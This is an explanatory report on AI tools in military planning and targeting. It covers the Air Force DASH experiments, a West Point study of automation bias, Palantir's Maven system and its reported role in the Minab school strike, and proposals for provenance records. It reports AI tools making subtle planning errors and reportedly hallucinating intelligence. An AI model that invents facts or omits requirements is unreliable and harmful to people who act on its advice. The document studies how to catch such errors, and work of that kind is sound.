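Park and colleagues want explainable AI throughout the system and are most specific about the final choice between plans. They say the interface should justify each predicted outcome, show in which phase a plan gains or loses an advantage, and identify what may need changing. COA-GPT's prompt presents every enemy unit as equally certain, whereas Park and colleagues propose a simple way to show uncertainty on the enemy map. Solid lines would mark units that friendly forces have observed, and dashed lines would mark units whose position the system has estimated.

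With separate stages, the staff could correct a mistake before it reaches the plan. An intelligence officer who sees the tank reserve drawn in dashed lines could send a drone to look, or move the reserve closer to the forest track on the map, before the system drafts anything. But the staff would have more to read, and any error they missed would carry through the later stages. The simulation might accurately show why the bridge plan wins, but against a wrong map of the enemy. Some parts of the design are also hard to explain, including the generative neural network that Park and colleagues suggest for estimating enemy positions. They have not tested the design and leave its validation in simulations to future work.

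They do observe that mission analysis demands more precision than any other stage, because flawed analysis leads to flawed plans. Current language models do poorly at it. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models the documents for ten invented crises and graded their mission analyses against 1,257 requirements written by experts. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of them. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, the pass rate was 58% for points that a single document stated outright and 33% for judgements that the model had to infer. These models mishandled known facts, for example by treating an unconfirmed report as true, in 44% of the cases where the test gave them a chance to. The study had no analyses by human staffs for comparison, so it doesn't show whether officers would do better.

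About six in ten failures to meet a requirement were omissions. In one case the documents named seven partner governments, and the model wrote only "willing regional partners". A faithful explanation of that analysis could still fail to reveal the omission, because it would cover only what the model had written. An officer would have to check the analysis against the documents or a separate list of mission requirements to find it.

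## Two experiments on checking machine advice: DASH and West Point

Checking one mission analysis against its documents is slow, and planning tools can produce many. In July 2025, at a US Air Force experiment in Las Vegas, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 answers to about 20 problems in an hour. The experiment was part of a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which pairs programmers with battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. A separate experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point measured how often cadets accepted wrong advice.

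### Three sprints in Las Vegas

In each DASH sprint, several companies and a team of Air Force programmers had up to two weeks to write software for one narrow step of battle management. In DASH-1, held in April 2025, that step was deciding what to do about something on the battlefield. The options ranged from striking an enemy target to refuelling friendly aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

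US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario unaided and then through a similar one with the new tools. Henley (2025) reported for the Air Force in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that decisions took a seventh of the time with the tools and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions. It made errors at about the same rate as the humans. The order of the runs may have improved the results with the tools a little, since the crews had already practised.

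In DASH-2, software tools helped battle managers choose the best available weapon system for a target by ranking the possible combinations. A combination can include a bomb on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence plane to support them and a data link between them. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives the figure of 6,000 answers and reports that the software was about as accurate as people. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, said that about 70% of one vendor's recommendations were valid and that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%.

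Major General Robert Claude, another member of the programme, was more guarded. He told reporters that the software wrote ten plans in about eight seconds while a human staff wrote three in 16 minutes, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). His account is compatible with the official claim about accuracy. If people and software were both wrong 30% of the time, the staff would produce about one bad plan in 16 minutes and the software three in about eight seconds.

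### A good weapon on a cloudy day

The mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor. The weapon might be available, within range and powerful enough. A battle manager who checked each of those facts separately would miss the fault, which lies in using that weapon in that weather.

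A specialist in the weapon would probably notice. But the DASH-2 scenario also included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities, which Air Force crews rarely handle. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that the exercise had made him think of using a satellite where he would normally think of a reconnaissance plane. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Staffs may therefore be least able to check the suggestions that add most to their own ideas.

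Many of the tools gave reasons for their rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that this made battle managers more confident. The added confidence is useful only if it was greater for sound recommendations than for faulty ones. The Air Force has released no figures on this.

### Why the people did so badly in DASH-3

In DASH-3, held in September 2025, battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce whole courses of action. They had to plan an airstrike, find new bases for aircraft whose home airfield was damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a drifting Navy ship. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, they took around 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of those plans were viable and tactically valid. The software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically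 valid.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund explained much of the gap. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified approximations of the weapons data they knew from their jobs, because clearing new software for the real data could have taken months. They had about 20 pages of briefing material, which they often forgot or misremembered.

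The software received the same material, but only after the winning company's programmers had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages for the algorithm. Much of the 97% may therefore reflect careful human work done before the timing began. In a real headquarters, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the orders or weapons data changed, and a mistake in it could affect every plan the tool produced.

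The comparison is also between the average human plan and the best of several tools. Henley gives no validity rate for the other tools. A commander who had to choose a tool before the exercise would not have known which one would perform best.

The DASH-3 simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The experiment therefore did not show that the programmers had solved the problem with clouds. Ohlund said that the team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but a plan without invented facts can still use the wrong sensor for the weather. Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

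### The work of checking 6,000 answers

Suppose a headquarters receives 6,000 options in an hour. It would have 1,800 invalid options at the 30% rate of the DASH-2 vendor before its fix, or 180 at the 3% rate of the best tool in DASH-3. At ten seconds per option, one officer would need almost 17 hours to look at them all. These figures only illustrate the load, because the two rates come from different tasks and Ohlund did not say whether that DASH-2 vendor was one of the two that produced 6,000 answers.

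In practice, a battle manager would read only the top of each ranked list. With 20 problems, 6,000 options come to 300 per problem, and the manager might read five of them. The last column of the table gives the chance that all five are valid, assuming errors are scattered at random through the list.

| Share of options invalid | Bad options in 6,000 | Bad options per problem | Chance that five options are all valid |
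|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,800 | 90 | 17% |
| 10% | 600 | 30 | 59% |
| 3% | 180 | 9 | 86% |

A good ranking would move bad options down the list and improve those odds. But errors in software often share a cause. One fix would have cut that DASH-2 vendor's share of invalid recommendations from about 30% to less than 10%, so a single fault caused roughly two thirds of them or more. If a tool ignores cloud, all five options at the top of the list may use infrared weapons on the same overcast day. Comparing them with one another would not reveal the mistake. An officer who understood the fault in one option, though, could reject all the others that shared it.

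The Air Force has since linked the tools. In a May 2026 experiment called MASH, one tool proposed actions against a target, a second matched weapons to those actions and a third added the supporting forces. An error at an early stage can then pass into the finished plan. If each tool were right 97% of the time, their errors were independent and nobody corrected them, about 91% of the final plans would be sound. At 90% accuracy, about 73% would be.

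The operators in MASH acted as expert evaluators who tested the software's decision logic and reported its limits to developers sitting behind them (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). One captain said the crew could complete five or six taskings in the time one had taken. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). After a further sprint, ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reported that the Air Force had designed the framework so that successful tools could move to classified networks. The article mentions data on the operators' workload but none on how many bad plans they caught.

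### Letting software apply the rules

A headquarters can spare its officers some of this work by having software check every plan against written rules. One rule might reject any infrared-guided weapon when the forecast shows cloud between the aircraft and the target, and another might reject any plan that assigns the same aircraft to two places at once. Software can apply such rules to 6,000 options quickly. Its rejections are also easy to trace, since it can record which rule rejected which plan.

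DASH-2's developers had little chance to build such a filter. Claude told The War Zone that two weeks was not enough "to build in the checks and balances". With more time, developers could add a rule about cloud cover, which might remove most of the bad plans from a tool that ignores weather. The remaining bad plans would be harder to find because they would contain mistakes nobody had thought to write a rule about.

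Rules also need correct data. The cloud rule fails if the forecast is six hours old or never reaches the software, and a participant in DASH-2 said the tools sometimes failed to recognise a message. A rule can also be too strict. If it bans infrared weapons whenever there is any cloud in the area, the staff loses sound plans and may never learn they existed, so it is worth showing officers a sample of the rejected plans.

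Testing can support a claim about a rule better than a claim about a whole planning system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that pursue goals through many steps and choose their own tools and sources. It reviews 240 testing practices and concludes that the record can't support broad claims about how such systems will behave in the field. As methods mature, it could support narrower claims, including claims about limits that software enforces while the system runs. Testers can try the cloud rule on thousands of plans and count its mistakes, but they can't establish in the same way that every plan that passes is good. The paper also warns that having an operator present does not amount to human oversight.

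Another kind of machine check runs the plan in a simulation. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype for leaders of small Army units, who often have only a few hours to plan. The prototype simulates a planned route from the map software that soldiers already use in a digital copy of a training village, with a squad of about ten on each side. A leader could use it to estimate how long the move will take. But it leaves out drones and scouting, and it doesn't use the simulator's weather function, so it could not catch the cloud error either. Corbett plans to study whether the system saves leaders time and mental effort.

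### What the cadets did

Filters leave some plans for people to judge, who may trust the software too much or too little. Both mistakes have happened in the military. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to faults in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

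According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake when, under extreme stress, they rejected the combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian. The War Zone reports a milder case from US tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, where a pilot who believed the assistant would be dangerous switched it off.

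Such cases don't show how common either failing is. To measure that, Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment in May 2025 with 236 of the 529 West Point cadets they had invited. Each cadet looked at pictures of aircraft and used the wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with time limits of ten or seven seconds. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

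After each first answer, most cadets received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. In some rounds, cadets received no advice and could not change their answer.

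The comparison group came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, who did the same task in 2022. Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 who had attended university and were no older than 25. The earlier survey found that reliance on AI advice rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background, peaked at 25% and dropped to 16% for those with the most. This measure counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it doesn't show how often the AI misled people.

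Kahn and colleagues separated right advice from wrong and used only the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong AI answer | 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to a correct AI answer | 229 of 516 trials (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 trials (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

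### Reading the percentages

In the first row, the cadets look harder to mislead than they were, because the denominators appear to include every easy round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Each of the 236 cadets did five easy rounds, for a total of 1,180. Four of the nine experimental conditions that gave wrong, right or no advice involved an AI, and four ninths of 1,180 is 524, close to the 516 in the table. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560, close to 1,592.

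The rate at which people followed wrong advice should be calculated only from the rounds where the advice was wrong. If that was about half of the rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258, or 7.8%, and the civilians in 143 of about 796, or 18%. The regression in the last row gives similar figures because it used only the 870 rounds with wrong advice that entered the analysis. It also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. For a commander who wants to know how often officers will accept a bad recommendation, the regression's 8.3% is the more relevant figure.

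The second row is much weaker evidence. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and as showing algorithm aversion if they did not follow correct advice. A cadet who first answered "friendly", was correctly told that the plane was friendly and kept that answer would seem to count as rejecting the advice. If half the advice was right, 229 refusals in about 258 rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Many of them had probably been right the first time, since they got 77% of the practice rounds correct. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The near-identical rates of 44.4% and 45.1% are therefore weak evidence about whether cadets are too sceptical of machines.

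The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. The civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, close to chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The regression still showed a gap after adjusting for practice scores. It showed no detectable effect of those scores or of AI background, so it doesn't support the idea that the cadets' knowledge of AI protected them. Military training could have done so, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the groups also differed in nationality, and the cadets took part three years later, after rapid growth in AI tools.

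The cadets also changed their answers about half as often as the civilians across all kinds of advice. Sticking with a first answer works well for somebody who can recognise the aircraft, but it would work poorly for an officer whose first plan rests on a false assumption.

### The effect of a test label

Cadets switched answers more often when the message described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it said testing was still going on (4.6%). It made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The young civilians responded to neither description, although the full sample of 9,000 had switched more often for well-tested advisers. The paper's summary table gives a higher overall switching rate for cadets, 14%, so the difference between the two rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

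This is encouraging for those who would rather give commanders a test record than an explanation, since future officers do seem to take such a record into account. But in this experiment the "extensively tested" label was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. The researchers had made both advisers right or wrong at random, so cadets who trusted the "tested" one more gained no accuracy by doing so.

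A good record can also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose 30% of the 6,000 options are bad, and officers catch 95% of the bad ones because they meet one every few minutes and stay alert. They would miss 90 of 1,800. If a better tool cut the share of bad options to 3% and the officers caught only half of them, they would miss 90 of 180. The better tool would save them a great deal of work, but just as many bad options would get through.

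The experiment could not test the other form of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them. In rounds without advice, the cadets gave one answer and moved on.

### Would an explanation have helped?

Neither DASH nor the West Point experiment tested whether an explanation helps an experienced staff find a flaw in a plan. The West Point cadets were students who judged pictures, and the AI gave them a verdict without a reason. The DASH battle managers worked on plans and could often see the software's reasons, but the published results describe how fast and how well the software performed. They don't compare the flaws people found with and without those reasons.

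Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team of officers asked a language model for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team built on it for half an hour before noticing, and even then one member said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. It can't show whether the officers would have noticed sooner if the model had listed the resources the plan assumed, or whether a fluent justification would have kept them working from the flawed plan for longer.

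Researchers have studied how extra display information affects operators and how explanations affect civilians, but the military question needs its own experiment. The Air Force could run one with the people and software it already brings to Las Vegas. It could plant known faults in some of the plans, such as using an infrared weapon under cloud, and show only half the crews the reasons for each plan. The evaluators could then record how many faulty plans each group accepted, how many sound ones it rejected and how long it took. The crews would need to know the weapons well. Otherwise, they might miss a fault only because they hadn't been taught how cloud affects an infrared sensor.

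## The Maven Smart System and the Minab school strike

An experiment with planted faults could measure how often officers catch bad advice, but in a war a fault may come to light only after people have died. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, cites officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry. They said that US Central Command, which carried out the strike, worked from data that still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that some of its staff had relied too much on the AI in their targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System.

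### From a detection to a proposed strike

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who spent sixteen-hour days searching drone video for threats. Its engineers expected image-recognition models to search the footage faster and alert analysts to anything of interest. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the models worked but weren't enough, because analysts still had to switch between eight disconnected screens. The Maven Smart System brings the work into one program. Stanley reported more than 50,000 users in May 2026.

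The system combines over 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times. A possible target can enter it as a new detection, such as a missile launcher the software finds in an image of a field, or from a file an intelligence agency opened years earlier, as the Minab site did.

In a video that Palantir posted in March, Stanley showed how the user then moves a detection into a workflow, a series of steps towards a decision by military leaders. Stanley said that people used to move detections by hand across eight or nine systems, as Lyngaas reports.

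According to press reports, the system then ranks targets and pairs them with weapons. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises two of these reports. The Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates and ordered them by importance. The Guardian reported that it recommends a weapon based on stocks and past performance against similar targets, and that it uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. The Decoder's summaries do not explain how the system calculates importance.

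People then review the proposal. The military calls the whole sequence, from finding a target to attacking it, the kill chain. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all taken part. Maven now comes between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. Staffs once needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg.

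Stanley testified that the time needed for targeting fell "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise it across Central Command's region fell from weeks to hours. Stanley didn't define either measure in the testimony or say how much of the time saved had previously been spent on checking.

### What Claude did, and who says so

Officials have said little on the record about language models in the war. The military confirmed that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Hegseth told senators that humans, not AI, make lethal decisions. Stanley credited Maven and a second data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets, but did not mention Claude.

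The more specific accounts, which come from unnamed sources, differ. Lyngaas's sources said that tools like Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A commander might treat a flagged target as close to a recommendation, but an analyst still has to investigate a point of interest.

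The reported numbers have also changed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The same outlet had earlier reported that Maven as a whole suggested hundreds of targets, and that US forces struck about 1,000.

Palantir's demonstrations show more than any official account describes. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes one in which a chatbot identifies a group of vehicles as a possible armoured battalion. The analyst can ask for drone pictures and then for courses of action. The chatbot offers an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team, and after a commander chooses, it plans routes and assigns equipment to jam enemy radios. The demonstration shows what the company says its product can do, but it isn't evidence that Central Command used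 the product this way over Iran.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The New York Times found from satellite images that the school was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The images also showed that the watchtowers were gone, three public entrances had been opened and a sports field had been painted on the asphalt. The school was also easy to find online, according to Aaj TV's *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence*, a repost of a Reuters investigation.

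The military's data was out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, citing CNN, reports that the compound's database entry was well over ten years old. People briefed on the preliminary findings told the New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency had given Central Command information on the building with a code marking it as a military target. Officers at Central Command then used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates.

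At least one analyst had seen the change and logged remarks about it in 2019, but in a system that had no connection to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. The officials who described this to Bloomberg did not say that anyone preparing the strike saw the remarks.

Several groups could have caught the error in 2026. Central Command officers are responsible for checking what intelligence agencies send them. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to compare it with newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. CNN's sources said analysts could not update everything before the strikes began. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, and the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list.

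The Pentagon had also cut most of the teams that work to prevent civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was usual but not required, and it is unclear whether it would have raised doubts about the school.

The missiles seem to have hit what the planners intended, so more accurate missiles would not have helped. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) carried the Washington Post's report that the school building itself was on the list. Reuters found that the school and at least six buildings in the compound were the only places struck within five kilometres over three days.

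American forces made a similar mistake without these tools in 1999, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. According to the New York Times, George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered as the workforce was spread thin.

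### Whether AI played a part

In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed the people who compile target lists and thought AI would probably have detected the changes in the satellite pictures.

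The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September also said that some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

These accounts are compatible. Some people supplied the wrong label, and others may have checked it less carefully because they thought the software would warn them. That would be a kind of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not test.

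Published accounts don't establish what role the AI's output played. The site went into Maven with its old classification and, in the Los Angeles Times's words, "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for the first day. A model may have ranked it highly, or officers may have put it there because it belonged to the Guard's navy. The accounts also don't establish whether Claude processed the record.

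A United Nations fact-finding mission has since raised the possibility of another bad input. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it adequately. The mission concluded that the strike was reckless and amounted to a war crime. A single age limit for intelligence would not suit both a commander's location, which can change within hours, and a building's use, which may stay the same for decades.

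The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this. Hegseth announced a formal investigation on 13 March, under a general from outside Central Command (Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026)). Officials say it has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers meant to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Representative Yassamin Ansari proposed a separate report on how the military used AI in the strikes on Iran (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Ansari, 2026).

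### What an approver can check in 86 seconds

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a congressional hearing in Washington, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said a person's approval may not be enough to keep humans in control of AI-enabled decisions. The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was better suited to examining the general problem than to establishing what happened at Minab.

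The pace of the strikes supports their concern. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so one officer approving them all in that time would have had about 86 seconds for each. The real figure is probably higher, because several officers share such work and can approve many fixed targets days ahead. Still, 86 seconds would give an officer time to read "naval facility" on a screen but not to order a new satellite image.

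War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight at this speed and should redesign it. It calls on allied governments to agree now on which judgements must stay with people, and to use the same technology to improve checking. Palantir has added a check of this kind to Maven since the Minab strike, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and the person said it had already caught some.

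### The age of a fact and the reason for a ranking

An officer reviewing a proposed target might ask where the data came from, how old it is, and why the model ranked the target highly. A provenance record can show the data's source and age, but only a faithful explanation of the model's output can account for the ranking.

Suppose a model did rank the Minab site, and the screen accurately explained that the model had classed it as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility, a type of site the commander had made a priority. That explanation would have reassured an officer who should have been worried. A note that nobody had compared the site with a satellite image for ten years would have been far more useful, even if the ranking remained unexplained.

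In other cases, the model would rank a building too high even though every input was recent and accurate. Suppose analysts checked a clinic last week and correctly labelled it as a building of unknown use. The model ranks it near the top because it has generators and steady vehicle traffic, which were signs of a headquarters in the training data. The officer needs to know that the generators and traffic caused the high ranking, because a clinic would have them too.

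AI tools can also invent facts. In September, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for investigations of Minab and of an aborted operation to intercept a ship. They cited reports that intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific had included possible AI hallucinations. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* says the material the senators released did not independently establish the incidents. If a model did invent the information, checking its date might not have exposed the error, since an invented fact can be recent. A request for the original report or sensor reading could have exposed it, because no such source would have existed.

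### A provenance record, field by field

Each important fact about a target would need its own provenance record, because the building's use and the commander's reported presence have different sources and ages. The table lists seven fields such a record could have.

| Field | What it holds | What it could expose before a strike | What it could show afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The original image or report, and the agency that supplied it | A fact with nothing behind it, or two "sources" copied from one entry | Where the error began |
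| Date | When someone or something observed the fact, not when a clerk last saved the file | An observation too old to rely on | Whether newer evidence existed at the time |
| Last human check | Who compared the fact with current evidence, when, and what they used | A site nobody has looked at since it changed | Whether the checker overlooked something visible |
| Transformations | Each merger, translation, summary or conversion of coordinates | A date or a doubt that a summary left out | The step that introduced the error |
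| Model version | The exact model, its settings, its instructions and its output | Use of an untested or withdrawn version | Whether the ranking changes when engineers rerun it with correct data |
| Approver | Who approved each stage, and what was on the screen | A review that nobody carried out | Who relied on what, and for how long they looked at it |
| Dissent | Objections from any connected system, and the replies to them | An objection that nobody has answered | Who received the warning and what they did |

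At Minab, the date and the last human check had the best chance of stopping the strike. The dissent field could have helped only if it covered the system in which the analyst wrote the 2019 note. Otherwise it would have been empty, and a hurried officer might have taken that to mean nobody objected. The field therefore needs to distinguish "searched, nothing found" from "not searched".

Software could act on some of these fields without a person reading them first. For example, it might hold back any building that no one has checked against an image in the past year. If each check took ten minutes, checking a list of 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or about 24 hours of nonstop work for seven officers. If the rule held back only 50 targets, one officer could check them in a little over eight hours.

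The rule would be much harder to follow if most of the list were old. CNN's sources suggest that Central Command had more entries than it had time to update, and a commander under orders to strike a thousand targets in a day would be tempted to waive the rule. The record could at least include the waiver and the name of the officer who granted it. Delay also matters less for a building than for a missile launcher that may move. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer, made a simpler recommendation in the Reuters investigation, which was to review target lists periodically and more closely. An army could do much of that review in peacetime.

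A provenance record won't catch every fault before a strike. An analyst who checked a site yesterday might have mistaken a school for a barracks, and the record would then show a recent date beside the wrong information. The record also can't show in advance that an officer is trusting Maven to do a check it was never meant to do, though investigators might infer this later from logs showing that the officer never opened the satellite image. The record should list checks by Palantir's new software in a separate field, or officers may mistake them for human checks.

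Investigators also need the evidence to have been preserved. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, the National Archives has told federal agencies to keep records of AI use and results if they rely on them in making decisions. To test how the model would have responded to a corrected record, investigators would need the model itself. Hours before the bombing began, the Trump administration announced a ban on Anthropic's products after a dispute over limits on their military use, and gave the department six months to phase them out. If the military no longer has the version of Claude it used in February, investigators could only read its old answers.

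### Agent Network and the longer trail

On 25 June 2026, while the Minab inquiry was still under way, the Pentagon launched Agent Network. According to MeriTalk, it will connect military users with AI agents that can analyse operational data and recommend courses of action. These agents work through a task in several steps and can use other programs. The network's first uses are in military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Stanley's office leads the project with the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a commentator's newsletter, noted that the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November.

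The aim is to give commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026). Tucker also noted concerns about how the military will govern the agents. Stanley promised to keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. By May, the department had already deployed more than 60,000 agents through its general AI platform for other work, such as searching federal law.

Suppose five agents prepare a target. One reads the intelligence database and passes on "Revolutionary Guard naval facility", leaving out that the entry is more than ten years old. A second finds the same words in a planning document that copied them from the database, and reports that two sources agree. A third ranks the site, a fourth picks a missile, and a fifth writes a paragraph for the commander. Each agent might do its task correctly on the information it received. The commander would still read about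 a confirmed military site, with no sign that both sources trace back to one old database entry.

To reconstruct this, investigators would need to know what each agent received, looked up and passed on, and which model version it ran on. If five agents each made four lookups for each of 1,000 targets in a day, they would add 20,000 lookups to the log. Unlike a fixed program, agents may make different lookups on another run, so engineers can't rely on rerunning the chain to recover a missing entry.

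The Pentagon could require every fact to keep its original source and date as it moves from agent to agent, and have software block any fact that arrives without them. Since no commander will read 20,000 entries before approving a strike, the screen could instead show the oldest fact the target depends on, the number of independent sources behind it, and the last time a person checked the site.

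## Displays that show an agent's plan, reasons and forecasts

In one Army experiment, adding a report's age to an explanation led people to accept more bad advice. The US Army Research Laboratory has spent years studying what an agent should show the person supervising it. An agent here is software, or a robot running it, that observes a situation and proposes or takes action. Much of this work uses the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which divides what a screen can show into the plan, the reasons for it and the expected result.

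### From Endsley's theory to the SAT model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) bases the model on a theory that the human-factors researcher Endsley published in 1995. In that theory, a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together and projects what will happen next. For instance, a fighter pilot sees three enemy aircraft close together, works out what the formation suggests about their purpose and judges how likely they are to attack.

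SAT turns these three steps into requirements for the screen:

- Level 1 shows the agent's current state, its goal and its proposed actions. In the river crossing, this could be boats leaving the bend at ten past three.
- Level 2 shows the reasons and constraints behind the plan, such as doubt about whether the bridge can carry a tank.
- Level 3 shows the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. The brigade should hold the far bank by six, for example, unless the river rises.

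Endsley's steps build on one another, since a person must perceive a situation before predicting how it will develop. Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information, so a designer can leave one out. They suggest that a person short of time may need only the plan and its predicted outcome. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department, pointed out that nobody had tested this suggestion.

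The aim of the model is calibrated reliance. Chen and colleagues stress that they don't expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display that shows an agent is unreliable should lower trust. Researchers therefore need to count how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, not just ask them how much they trust the agent.

### Choosing between Plan A and Plan B

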